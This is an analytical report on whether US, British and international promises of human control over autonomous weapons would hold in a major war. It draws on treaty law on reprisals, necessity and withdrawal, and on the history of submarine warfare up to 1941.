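# Whether peacetime commitments to human control over weapons would survive a major war

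## What has been promised about human control of weapons

Human control of weapons means that a person decides on the use of force, or can at least stop it. Armed forces are buying weapons that can find and attack targets on their own, and several governments have promised to keep some form of human control over them. The United States and Britain made some of the most detailed promises, at times when neither was fighting for its survival. It is an open question whether such promises would last through a major war, in which a state faces an opponent of comparable strength and may lose.

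Those who expect the promises to fail point to battlefield pressures. Once the enemy jams a drone's radio link to its pilot, the drone is of little use unless it can pick its own target. Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, adds in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons may make up for shortages of frontline troops and, if they are cheap, may be expendable. Some also fear being the only side to hold back. Al Carns, as Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

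One reason to expect more of these commitments to survive is that commanders have their own reasons to want control. In Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), a top American special operations officer warned that troops must be careful that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". The historical evidence supports both sides. In both world wars navies sank merchant ships on sight despite earlier rules, but in the second the main powers in Europe did not use poison gas on the battlefield. Part of the disagreement is about wording, because governments have phrased their promises so loosely that careful readers can differ over what would break one.

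### Degrees of autonomy

Most of the debate uses definitions from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon sorts weapons by who selects the target, where selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It need not use artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself, arguably meets the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

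A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Pentagon gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a specific target group. The category of all tanks of a certain model does not qualify, however precisely the software can recognise them. The software may still track and rank targets, time the shot and steer the final approach. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and detonate on impact even after losing the signal.

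An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drones in roughly these terms, saying that they could carry out the whole mission and that a person could step in. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on each attack. By that account, the Altius is semi-autonomous in practice, so the label depends on how a force chooses to operate the weapon as well as on what the weapon can do.

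Academics and campaigners more often talk about a loop of decisions. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot attack until a person approves, while with a human "on the loop", it attacks unless a person intervenes. Just Security matches the two phrases to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories, but only roughly. For example, a pilot who fires a homing missile at a chosen aircraft is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if nobody can call the missile back.

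AI safety researchers have a particular reason to care where these lines end up, because a system that learns from examples can perform well in tests and then go wrong when conditions no longer resemble the examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists this among the field's basic problems. In war, the enemy deliberately creates unfamiliar conditions by jamming, hiding and setting out decoys. The Pentagon recognises the danger and requires testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". An army that stopped requiring a human decision in mid-war would be giving software lethal authority just when its earlier tests had become a poor guide, and perhaps before anyone had finished testing it.

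Two Ukrainian drones that hit an oil facility in Latvia in May 2026 may have selected it without human control. Western officials told the Financial Times that, according to one theory in the Latvian military, the drones were heading for a Russian oil site and locked on to the wrong one, possibly after Russian jamming. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. The cause remains uncertain, and drones with pilots can also go astray.

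### The commitments, from national policy to treaty talks

The law of war already requires anyone using autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The promises below specifically concern the role a person must play in their use.

The American directive is the most elaborate national policy. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no fixed level. It does not ban autonomous weapons, though senior officials must approve some of them before development and again before fielding. Certain uses, mostly defensive, are exempt, and approval can be waived for urgent military need. Officials and soldiers must obey the directive, which makes it firmer than a diplomatic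 statement, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking any other state. In 2026 the White House ordered the department to review and update it within 90 days. Just Security interprets the 2023 text to mean that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has never directly said that it is not using them.

The main promise between states is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The US State Department launched it in February 2023 at a summit in The Hague and published a revised version that November. By late 2024 more than fifty states had endorsed it, including Britain but not China or Russia. Endorsing states agree that their military AI should comply with international law and operate within a responsible human chain of command. They also agree to have senior officials oversee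 high-consequence uses such as weapons, to test systems rigorously, and to keep the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not commit them to having a person approve each target. It is also not legally binding, so a government that disregarded it in wartime would displease its allies but face no legal claim for breaking it.

The February version included a statement that states should keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. This was the document's most definite demand for human control, and the November version omits it, after nine months of redrafting in peacetime. In November 2024, however, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

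Thirteen years of talks have produced no treaty that would bind states to one another on autonomous weapons. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can stop a proposal. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, including, as Blanchard notes, that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using these weapons. China, Russia and the United States all belong to the convention, so all three share this commitment. It is a weak commitment to human control, because a commander can take responsibility for a weapon that chose its own target.

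The parties held their seventh review conference in Geneva in November 2026. By then, government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules but not on whether they would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). An earlier draft called for "appropriate human judgement and control" but did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, a gap that the British campaign group Article 36 criticised in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 states supported binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters.

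Ukraine, though at war and using increasingly autonomous drones, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol on autonomous weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. Over the next two years the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Until 2028 at the earliest, the convention is therefore unlikely to impose any duty specifically about human control of autonomous weapons on a state that goes to war.

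### Britain, China and Russia

In 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the government told the UN that it had no fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that operate without such involvement or outside human responsibility, and did not intend to develop any. This class is narrower than the Pentagon's class of autonomous weapons, which includes a missile that picks its own target. Britain could field such a missile without breaking its promise, as long as the ministry judged the human involvement in launching it to be appropriate.

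Press reports around the start of June 2026 that British policy was about to change overstated the rule that Britain might give up, because the 2022 wording never guaranteed that a person would pick every target. Semafor wrote that British officials were considering lifting requirements that humans should always choose targets. The Financial Times report that Semafor was summarising does describe officials who want human involvement to be optional, and Carns said there might be exceptional circumstances in which machines made targeting decisions. But he also insisted, with some justification, that his views fitted existing policy, and pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

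Those reports mention no announced change of policy afterwards, and the phrase is still in use. Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, repeated it in a parliamentary answer confirming that Britain had joined the consensus on preparing a new UN instrument, which is summarised in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. By contrast, in April 2024 the defence minister the Earl of Minto told the House of Lords that such an instrument would be "a gift to our adversaries", as reported in Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons* (2024). The wording may change again. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) allocates over £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years and promises new policy frameworks on the responsible use of AI.

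China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started, so a weapon with a working off switch would fall outside the ban.

Russia holds that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Its procedural objections at the November conference led to several formal meetings being cancelled, according to diplomats cited in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

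### What it would mean for a promise to survive

A promise should count as surviving a war if, during the fighting, people still make the decisions that their government said they would make. A few exceptions would not settle the question. But if every new weapon came under an exception, the promise would have failed, even if its text were still in force.

Formal withdrawal ends a commitment publicly, because the government announces that it no longer applies. A government can withdraw a national policy with little more than a signature. A protocol under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would be harder to leave. Article 9 of the convention makes a departing state wait a year, and if it is at war when the year runs out, it stays bound until the conflict ends.

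A government can also avoid a rule legally by using an exception written into it, such as the Pentagon's urgent-need waiver. Officials can then truthfully say they are following the policy while using the exception for the weapons that matter most.

A state can weaken a commitment by reinterpreting it, without invoking an exception. Suppose a ministry has always taken "context-appropriate human involvement" to mean that an operator confirms each target. Under pressure, it could decide that a commander's choice of area and time is enough involvement, so operators would no longer have to confirm targets even though the wording had not changed. Outsiders might learn of this from a change in doctrine or training, or not at all.

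In a silent breach, the armed forces do what their government still denies doing. Autonomous weapons are suited to this because a drone that chose its own target can leave much the same wreckage as one whose pilot chose it. A News points out that public information does not always establish how far a person was involved in a particular attack. Ukraine is probably the most closely watched drone war so far. Even there, the first documented civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement reportedly date only from July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three people, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). Earlier cases may have gone unrecognised.

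## Legal grounds for setting aside a rule in wartime

A government that openly abandons a wartime rule usually claims that the law allows it to. Sometimes the treaty itself permits this, through a clause that suspends the rule when a state outside the treaty joins the war or an enemy breaks the rule, or that lets a party withdraw. Governments have also relied on the general doctrines of reprisal and military necessity, which treaties and courts have narrowed since the nineteenth century. Diplomats drafting a protocol on autonomous weapons would have to choose among such terms, and their choices would affect what a state at war could lawfully do.

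### General participation clauses

In 1868 a military commission that Russia had convened in St Petersburg agreed to ban small explosive projectiles because it judged that they made wounds worse without any military gain. The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* covered any projectile under 400 grams that was explosive or carried inflammable material. Under its general participation clause, the ban applied only in a war between parties and would "cease to be compulsory" from the moment a non-party joined either side.

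Suppose France and Prussia, both parties to the treaty, were at war, and a small state that had never signed it joined the French side. The ban would then lapse for everyone, so even French and Prussian troops could fire explosive bullets at each other. One practical argument for this clause is that allied troops fight side by side, and an army could hardly use different ammunition against each. But the clause also let a country at war escape the ban by finding an ally outside the treaty.

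The 1899 and 1907 Hague conventions on land warfare, whose annexed regulations cover matters such as prisoners, bombardment and occupied territory, kept the same kind of clause. The 1899 text closely followed the St Petersburg wording. Under Article 2 of the 1907 text, *Hague Convention IV*, the rules apply only between the parties, "and then only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention".

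Serbia and Montenegro had not ratified the 1907 convention when war broke out in 1914, though Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, France, Britain and Belgium had. Read literally, Article 2 therefore released those six from the 1907 rules even in their dealings with one another. The practical effect was limited because Article 4 kept the 1899 convention in force for states that had ratified only the earlier text, including Serbia and Montenegro, and the two sets of regulations were nearly the same.

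The preamble to the 1899 *Convention with respect to the laws and customs of war on land* provided another safeguard. It acknowledged that the regulations could not foresee every case, but said the remaining ones should not be "left to the arbitrary judgment of the military Commanders". In those cases people would still be protected by international law, as derived from established usage, the laws of humanity and the public conscience. Lawyers call this passage the Martens clause, after the Russian delegate who proposed it. It dealt with gaps in the regulations, but it also supported the idea that some duties hold even where no treaty applies.

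At Nuremberg in 1946, lawyers for the German defendants invoked the general participation clause, arguing that the 1907 Hague convention did not apply because several belligerents in the Second World War had never joined it. The judges did not decide whether the clause covered the case, because they held that by 1939 all civilised nations recognised the Hague rules as a statement of the existing laws and customs of war. Custom binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty, so the rules applied regardless of the clause.

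Custom would be a poor safeguard for a new rule on human control, since the Hague rules had been in print for decades before judges recognized them as custom. But treaty drafters have since addressed the problem directly. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 bind their parties toward one another even if another belligerent is not a party. Article 7 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum for the talks on autonomous weapons, applies the same principle to the Convention's protocols. If Britain and Russia had joined a protocol on human control and North Korea had not, North Korea's entry into a war between them would release neither from its obligations to the other.

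### Reciprocity reservations

The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which had 146 parties in April 2025, bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war. Its parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders (2026) concludes from this phrase that the Protocol works as a contract, so if one belligerent uses gas, its opponent may reply with gas. He also concludes that it does not protect colonies, insurgent groups or states that have not joined.

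Many governments stated this explicitly in a reciprocity reservation, a state's declaration that a rule ceases to bind it toward an enemy that breaks the rule. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all made one, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Under Israel's version, in the United Nations' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* (1971), the Protocol "shall ipso facto cease to be binding on the State of Israel" toward an enemy state if that state's army or an ally's violates it, or if irregular forces, groups or even individuals operating from its territory do.

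Two features of that text make it easy to use. The words "ipso facto" make the release automatic, so the state need not warn the enemy or wait for an answer. Because the acts of individuals can also trigger the release, a state could lose the Protocol's protection through an attack that its government neither ordered nor wanted. Nigeria's reservation of 1968 is narrower, since only the armed forces of a state or its allies can trigger it. Mongolia's covers violations against Mongolia's allies as well as against Mongolia itself, but frees Mongolia from its obligations only toward the state responsible.

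NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a reference page from a Washington research group, concludes that the reservations and the Protocol's contractual character turned a ban on using gas into an agreement not to use it first. In May 1942, Winston Churchill warned that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. His warning fitted this reading, since Britain's reservation also covered attacks on other parties.

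Most states that made reservations to the Geneva Protocol have now withdrawn them, according to Zanders. NTI lists 23 that have not, among them China, India, Israel, North Korea and the United States. Its list is undated and NTI no longer updates it, so the current figure may be slightly different. Withdrawals began in the 1990s. In *The Geneva Protocol of 1925* (2013), a paper for a conference of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, Russia, Iran and three other states complained that no state had withdrawn a reservation since 2002. The United Nations learned of no withdrawals between late 2014 and 2016. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 181 to none for *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, which again asked the remaining states to withdraw their reservations.

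Few of the 23 states could lawfully act on their reservations. All but Israel and North Korea are parties to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons. Zanders explains that each party commits itself separately, so another state's breach does not release it.

A state may normally suspend a treaty that another party has seriously breached, even without a reservation. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. It is debatable whether that exception would cover a duty of human control. Campaigners who object to machines killing people would probably argue that it would, while a government that saw the duty as a limit on equipment might disagree.

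Reciprocity would also be harder to apply to human control than to gas. Gas leaves chemical traces and characteristic injuries, though investigators can still disagree over who released it. Drone wreckage may not show whether a machine chose the target. If a protocol on human control lapsed whenever an enemy broke it, a government could claim that enemy drones were already picking their own targets, and other states would struggle to check the claim.

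### Belligerent reprisals

A belligerent reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act of war, done to make an enemy stop its own violations. A state can carry one out without a treaty clause allowing it, but only if the enemy has actually broken the law and ignored a warning to stop. The reprisal must be proportionate to the violation and must end once the enemy complies. Courts and military manuals add that the decision belongs to senior commanders or the government, partly because soldiers who retaliate on their own initiative may simply be taking revenge.

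The classic authority on the first three conditions is the Naulilaa arbitration between Portugal and Germany, named after a frontier post in Angola. In October 1914 Portuguese soldiers there killed three Germans from neighbouring South West Africa after a meeting that went wrong, partly because of an interpreter's mistakes. German troops then attacked several Portuguese posts. In 1928 the arbitrators rejected Germany's claim that this was a lawful reprisal. They found that the deaths had come from a misunderstanding and not from a Portuguese breach of law, that Germany had not first asked for redress, and that its response was out of all proportion. Portugal was still neutral at the time, so this was not strictly a belligerent reprisal, but lawyers have since applied the same tests to reprisals in wartime.

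These conditions did not stop governments from making doubtful claims of reprisal. Britain and Germany both defended their campaigns against merchant shipping in the First World War as reprisals, and governments justified raids on cities in the Second World War in similar terms. Each side could describe its latest step as a response to the other's. Treaties in the following decades therefore banned reprisals against whole groups of people and objects. A 1929 convention already protected prisoners of war, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 extended the ban to the wounded and to civilians in enemy hands.

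Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, restricts reprisals much further than the conventions do. It forbids them against civilians generally, including those in enemy territory, and against civilian objects, cultural sites, food and water supplies, the natural environment, dams and nuclear power stations. It does not forbid reprisals against enemy troops, so a state that had promised human control over attacks on soldiers might still claim a right to set the promise aside as a reprisal, after a proper warning. Drafters could close that gap with the phrase "never under any circumstances."

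Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998 with a reservation that kept its right of reprisal, subject to all the conditions that lawyers had attached to that right. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or protected objects, Britain regards itself as entitled to take measures that the protocol would otherwise prohibit. It may do so only to make the enemy stop, after the enemy has disregarded a formal warning, and "after a decision taken at the highest level of government". The measures must not be disproportionate, must respect the 1949 Geneva Conventions and must end when the violations do.

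In 2000 judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia declared that customary law forbids any state to take reprisals against civilians anywhere. The case, Kupreškić, concerned the Bosnian village of Ahmići, where Croat forces killed more than a hundred Muslims in April 1993. The judges acknowledged that state practice was thin and relied heavily on the Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience. If they were right, the ban covers the United States, which has not ratified Additional Protocol I, and leaves Britain's reservation with little effect. Britain's 2004 military manual called the reasoning unconvincing. The objection has some force, because custom normally depends on what states do and accept as law, and Britain had reserved the opposite position two years before the judgment.

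### Military necessity

Lawyers disagree about how much military necessity can excuse. In 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union army issued a code of conduct written by Francis Lieber. Article 14 of the Lieber Code limits military necessity to measures that are both "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and lawful under the law and usages of war. Article 16 adds that necessity never justifies cruelty, torture to extract confessions or the use of poison.

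Lieber wrote exceptions into some rules. Troops normally had to accept an enemy's surrender, but Article 60 of his code let a commander refuse "in great straits", when his own unit's survival made it impossible to take prisoners. Modern law has abolished that exception, but it shows that in Lieber's system necessity could excuse a departure from a rule where the rule itself provided for one.

Lieber's code treated necessity as a limit on what armies could lawfully do, but some German writers of the late nineteenth century, including the jurist Carl Lueder, argued that necessity could override the law. They held that Kriegsraison, the demands of war in an extreme case, took precedence over Kriegsmanier, the ordinary customs of war. An army could therefore set aside the rules if following them would stop it from achieving the purpose of the war or escaping extreme danger.

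The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pleaded necessity before the Reichstag on 4 August 1914. He said that German troops had occupied Luxembourg and were perhaps already in Belgium. The Spectator (1914) pointed out that he knew the invasion of Belgium had begun that morning. He conceded that entering the two countries was "contrary to the dictates of international law". But he argued that France was ready to invade and could wait, while Germany could not, and that "necessity knows no law". He said Germany would make good the wrong once it had reached its military goal.

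Germany could have tried a narrower legal argument. Prussia had guaranteed Belgian neutrality in the treaties of 1831 and 1839, and Germany had ratified a 1907 Hague convention that made neutral territory inviolable. *Germany and the Neutrality of Belgium*, a 1914 editorial in the American Journal of International Law, observed that the convention had a general participation clause, under which it applied only if all the belligerents were parties, and that Serbia had not ratified it. Germany could have used the clause to argue that the convention did not apply, but the 1839 guarantee would still have bound it. Bethmann Hollweg did not make this argument in the passage the newspapers printed. He did not quite adopt Kriegsraison either, since he admitted a breach and promised compensation, while on Lueder's theory there would have been no breach.

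In 1948, American tribunals at Nuremberg rejected the broad doctrine that military necessity can override the laws of war. In the Hostages case, against German generals who had commanded in south-eastern Europe, the judges held that armies must follow the rules "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war". Yet they acquitted the defendant Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating the Norwegian region of Finnmark during the retreat of 1944. The Hague regulations allow destruction that the necessities of war imperatively demand. The judges thought in hindsight that the devastation had probably been unnecessary, but accepted that Rendulic had honestly expected a Soviet pursuit. Even an exception written into a rule can therefore excuse a great deal when judges consider the situation as the commander saw it.

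In the Krupp case, the defence for managers of the German arms company argued that the Hague rules did not apply in total war. The judges replied that states had made the rules precisely for war, and that letting each belligerent disregard them whenever it thought its own position critical would "abrogate the laws and customs of war entirely". The argument is strong because both sides in a major war are likely to think themselves in extreme danger. But the judges were ruling on defendants from a defeated country, three years after the fighting had ended. No court could have stopped the invasion of Belgium in 1914, and a government that expects to win may give little thought to what a court would say later.

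### Withdrawal clauses

Many treaties let a party leave after giving notice. The Hague conventions required a year's notice. Withdrawal terms matter most for a state that already expects a war, and they differ sharply among modern arms treaties.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is among the strictest weapons treaties. Article 19 forbids reservations, and Article 20 allows a state to withdraw six months after it gives notice and fully explains its reasons. But if the state is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions has the same rule on wartime withdrawal, and the convention under which states are discussing autonomous weapons has a similar one.

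A state can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice, even in the middle of a war, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, but the promise binds them only while they remain members. A state that left would still have to respect the Geneva Protocol and customary law.

Under the mine treaty, a government that gives notice of withdrawal and is attacked in the fifth month must keep the ban for the whole war, perhaps when it most wants the mines. A government that foresees the danger can avoid this by leaving a year earlier. The rule therefore gives governments a reason to withdraw early, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did in 2025 and 2026, when they were not at war. A human-control protocol that barred withdrawal during war could have the same effect,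 and states that feared invasion might not join at all.

### Declarations and internal directives

A state that endorsed the Political Declaration on military AI needs none of these grounds to stop following it, because the declaration is not binding. There would be no legal breach to excuse as necessity or reprisal, and no notice period. The government might still tell its allies that the enemy had abandoned human control first, since that would sound better than admitting a change of mind. But it would not have to prove the claim, issue a warning or keep its response proportionate.

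The Pentagon can change Directive 3000.09 even more easily, since it can rewrite the text on its own authority. The directive also has its own necessity exception, a waiver for urgent need, like the exceptions Lieber wrote into particular rules.

Dropping either commitment would leave the general law of war in force. A commander who released drones that could not distinguish soldiers from civilians would still need a legal excuse, even if no directive required a person to approve the attack. The Nuremberg judgments and Additional Protocol I left few such excuses. If the drones could make that distinction, a commander might let them attack without human approval and break no binding rule, because no treaty yet specifically requires that approval.

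An internal order can eventually become part of international law. The Lieber Code was an order to the Union army in the American Civil War, and the US government could have revoked it at any time. But other governments drew on it for their own manuals, and it helped shape the Hague regulations of 1899, thirty-six years after Lieber wrote it. The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, and no treaty has yet adopted the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

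## Submarine warfare: from the prize rules to sinking on sight

The rules protecting merchant ships from submarines broke down in both world wars, although by 1939 they had almost none of the legal ways out that other treaties contained. They grew out of the prize rules, which date from the age of sail. Under those rules, a warship could stop a merchant ship, search it, and capture it if it belonged to the enemy or carried contraband. It could sink the ship only after bringing the crew and passengers to safety. A crew that persistently refused to stop, or fought back, lost this protection.

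A cruiser could follow these rules at little risk, because it had armour and far heavier guns than any freighter. A submarine depended on hiding. Gay (2026) explains in the document collection *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* that a submarine that surfaced to question a ship exposed itself to gunfire and ramming. The British added to the danger with Q-ships, armed vessels disguised as harmless freighters, whose crews waited for a submarine to come close before opening fire. A submarine also had too few men to sail a captured ship into port and no room for its passengers, so its commander usually had to sink the ship and leave the people in lifeboats.

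### Pledges and reversals, 1915 to 1917

In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone, where its submarines would destroy enemy merchant ships and neutral ships would enter at their own risk. Germany called this a reprisal for the British blockade, which was cutting off its trade with neutral countries. On 7 May a submarine sank the British liner Lusitania without warning, killing 1,197 of the 1,960 people aboard, including more than 120 Americans. In August another submarine sank the liner Arabic, again killing Americans. After protests from President Woodrow Wilson, the German ambassador promised on 1 September that submarines would sink liners only after warning them and protecting the lives of non-combatants, unless the liners tried to escape or resisted.

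The Arabic pledge did not cover other merchant ships. In March 1916 a submarine torpedoed the Sussex, a French Channel ferry, killing at least fifty people, and Wilson threatened to break off diplomatic relations. On 4 May Germany extended its promise to all merchant ships, inside and outside the war zone. But it reserved the right to reconsider if the United States failed to make Britain respect the law of the sea. Wilson refused to accept that condition, so the two governments disagreed from the start about what Germany had promised.

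The Sussex pledge lasted almost nine months. Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), chief of the German Admiralty Staff, argued for ending it in a memorandum of 22 December. He estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, 3 million of them neutral. If submarines could sink ships on sight, he expected them to destroy 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months. He also expected fear to keep away two-fifths of the neutral shipping, another 1.2 million tons. He thought the combined loss of 39 per cent would force Britain to ask for peace within five months. The limited campaign then in progress was sinking about 400,000 tons a month, which would cut British trade by only about 18 per cent.

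Holtzendorff accepted that his plan would probably bring the United States into the war, but he argued that there would be too few ships to carry American troops across the Atlantic in large numbers. He said the campaign had to begin by 1 February 1917 for Germany to win before the next harvest. He also wanted to give the neutrals no time to prepare, because he thought panic was essential to success. On 8 January Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, the chief of the army's general staff, said that the army fully expected war with America and that the situation "cannot get any worse". Germany's leaders approved the campaign the next day, and their ambassador told Washington on 31 January, hours before it began.

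For several months, according to Gay, submarines sank ships at or above the forecast rate, and in April 1917 they sank more than 800,000 tons. But Britain put its merchant ships into protected convoys, rationed food and, contrary to the forecast, kept fighting. The United States declared war on 6 April. The historian Holger Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, describes the promise of victory as one of "slide-rule calculations". Over the whole war submarines sank about 5,000 merchant ships, totalling some 12 million tons.

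### The rules of 1930 and 1936

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. According to *Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping*, a US Naval War College volume, the British delegate Lord Lee called the submarine "a weapon of murder and piracy". He argued that its construction made it unable to rescue the people it put in the water. Other powers, France above all, wanted to keep their submarines. The conference instead produced a treaty that would have made commanders who broke the prize rules liable to trial as if for piracy. France never ratified it, and it never took effect.

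The London Naval Treaty of 1930, which mainly limited the size of fleets, took up the subject again in Article 22. The article had two rules:

1. Submarines must follow the same rules of international law as surface ships in their dealings with merchant ships.
2. Except when a merchant ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists visit or search, no warship may sink or disable it without first placing its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the sea and weather are suitable and either land or a ship able to take the people aboard is close by.

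The drafters dropped the criminal penalties of 1922. Otto Kranzbühler, the naval lawyer who defended Admiral Karl Dönitz, later argued at Nuremberg that the powers had realised penal law could not solve the problems of naval warfare, according to Harvard Law School's transcript of the trial. Governments may also have wanted to protect their own officers from prosecution.

Article 22 had no expiry date, unlike the limits on fleets. In 1936 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy confirmed it in a separate protocol and invited other states to join without limit of time. Germany did so that November. It had already told Britain in June 1935 that it would accept the rules "irrespective of whether they are adhered to by all other Powers", as the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament (Hansard, 1935). Germany had given up in advance the argument that the rules depended on everyone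 else keeping them, though it could still claim a right of reprisal. The protocol remains in force, with 53 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*.

### From the Athenia to the total blockade

German submarines entered the Second World War under orders that followed the protocol. Dönitz, who commanded them, testified that they were guided by the German Prize Ordinance, which the navy had taken almost word for word from the 1936 text. But on 3 September 1939, within hours of Britain's declaration of war, a German submarine torpedoed the British liner Athenia without warning, killing more than 100 people. The commander had apparently mistaken it for a warship. Hitler then forbade attacks on passenger ships, and Germany publicly denied responsibility.

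Over the next year the navy removed the restrictions a few at a time. Most of these steps appear in the Nuremberg judgment on Dönitz, which the French history site PHDN reproduces.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early in the war | German submarines may attack merchant ships that sail in convoy, refuse to stop or use their radios on sighting a submarine. |
| 21 September 1939 | They may attack any ship, including a neutral one, that sails without lights at night in the English Channel. |
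| 1 October 1939 | The British Admiralty announces that merchant ships have orders to ram submarines if possible. |
| 17 October 1939 | German submarines may attack all enemy merchant ships without warning. |
| 24 November 1939 | Germany warns neutral states that it can no longer take for granted the safety of their ships around Britain and the French coast. |
| 1 January 1940 | Submarines may attack Greek ships in a zone around Britain, and ships of any nationality in part of the Bristol Channel. |
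| 6 January 1940 | They may attack all ships in a defined area of the North Sea. |
| 18 January 1940 | They may attack without warning near enemy coasts wherever Germany can pretend that a mine caused the loss. American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships remain exempt. |
| 17 August 1940 | Germany declares a total blockade and threatens to sink any ship, neutral or enemy, in a wide zone around the British Isles. |

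The prosecution at Nuremberg claimed that Germany had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from the first day of the war and cited the law only as a disguise. The dated orders do not fit that claim well, since the navy would not have needed a series of permissions for something it was already doing. But they do show that the German command repeatedly used one exception as the starting point for the next.

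British conduct made some of these steps easier to defend. Following a 1938 Admiralty handbook, Britain armed its merchant ships, often gave them naval escorts and told them to report submarines by radio. A submarine commander who surfaced and ordered such a ship to stop could expect shellfire, ramming or an approaching destroyer. The Admiralty had good reason to prepare merchant ships after Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign of 1917. But each measure also made them more like warships, which weakened the distinction the rule depended on.

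That reasoning could not justify attacks on neutral ships that carried no guns and sent no reports to the Royal Navy. Germany decided which neutrals to spare mainly by their importance to it. The four countries exempted in January 1940 were all powers that Germany wanted as allies or did not want as enemies, while small trading nations such as Greece were not exempt.

The order to pretend that mines had caused the losses was meant to hide a breach. Kranzbühler explained in his closing speech (Harvard Law School, *Transcript for IMT*, 1946) that the navy wanted to leave the enemy uncertain about which weapon had sunk its ships. A submerged submarine and a mine could leave similar evidence. Ambiguous drone wreckage could likewise help a government hide that it had departed from a promise of human control.

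### The American order of 7 December 1941

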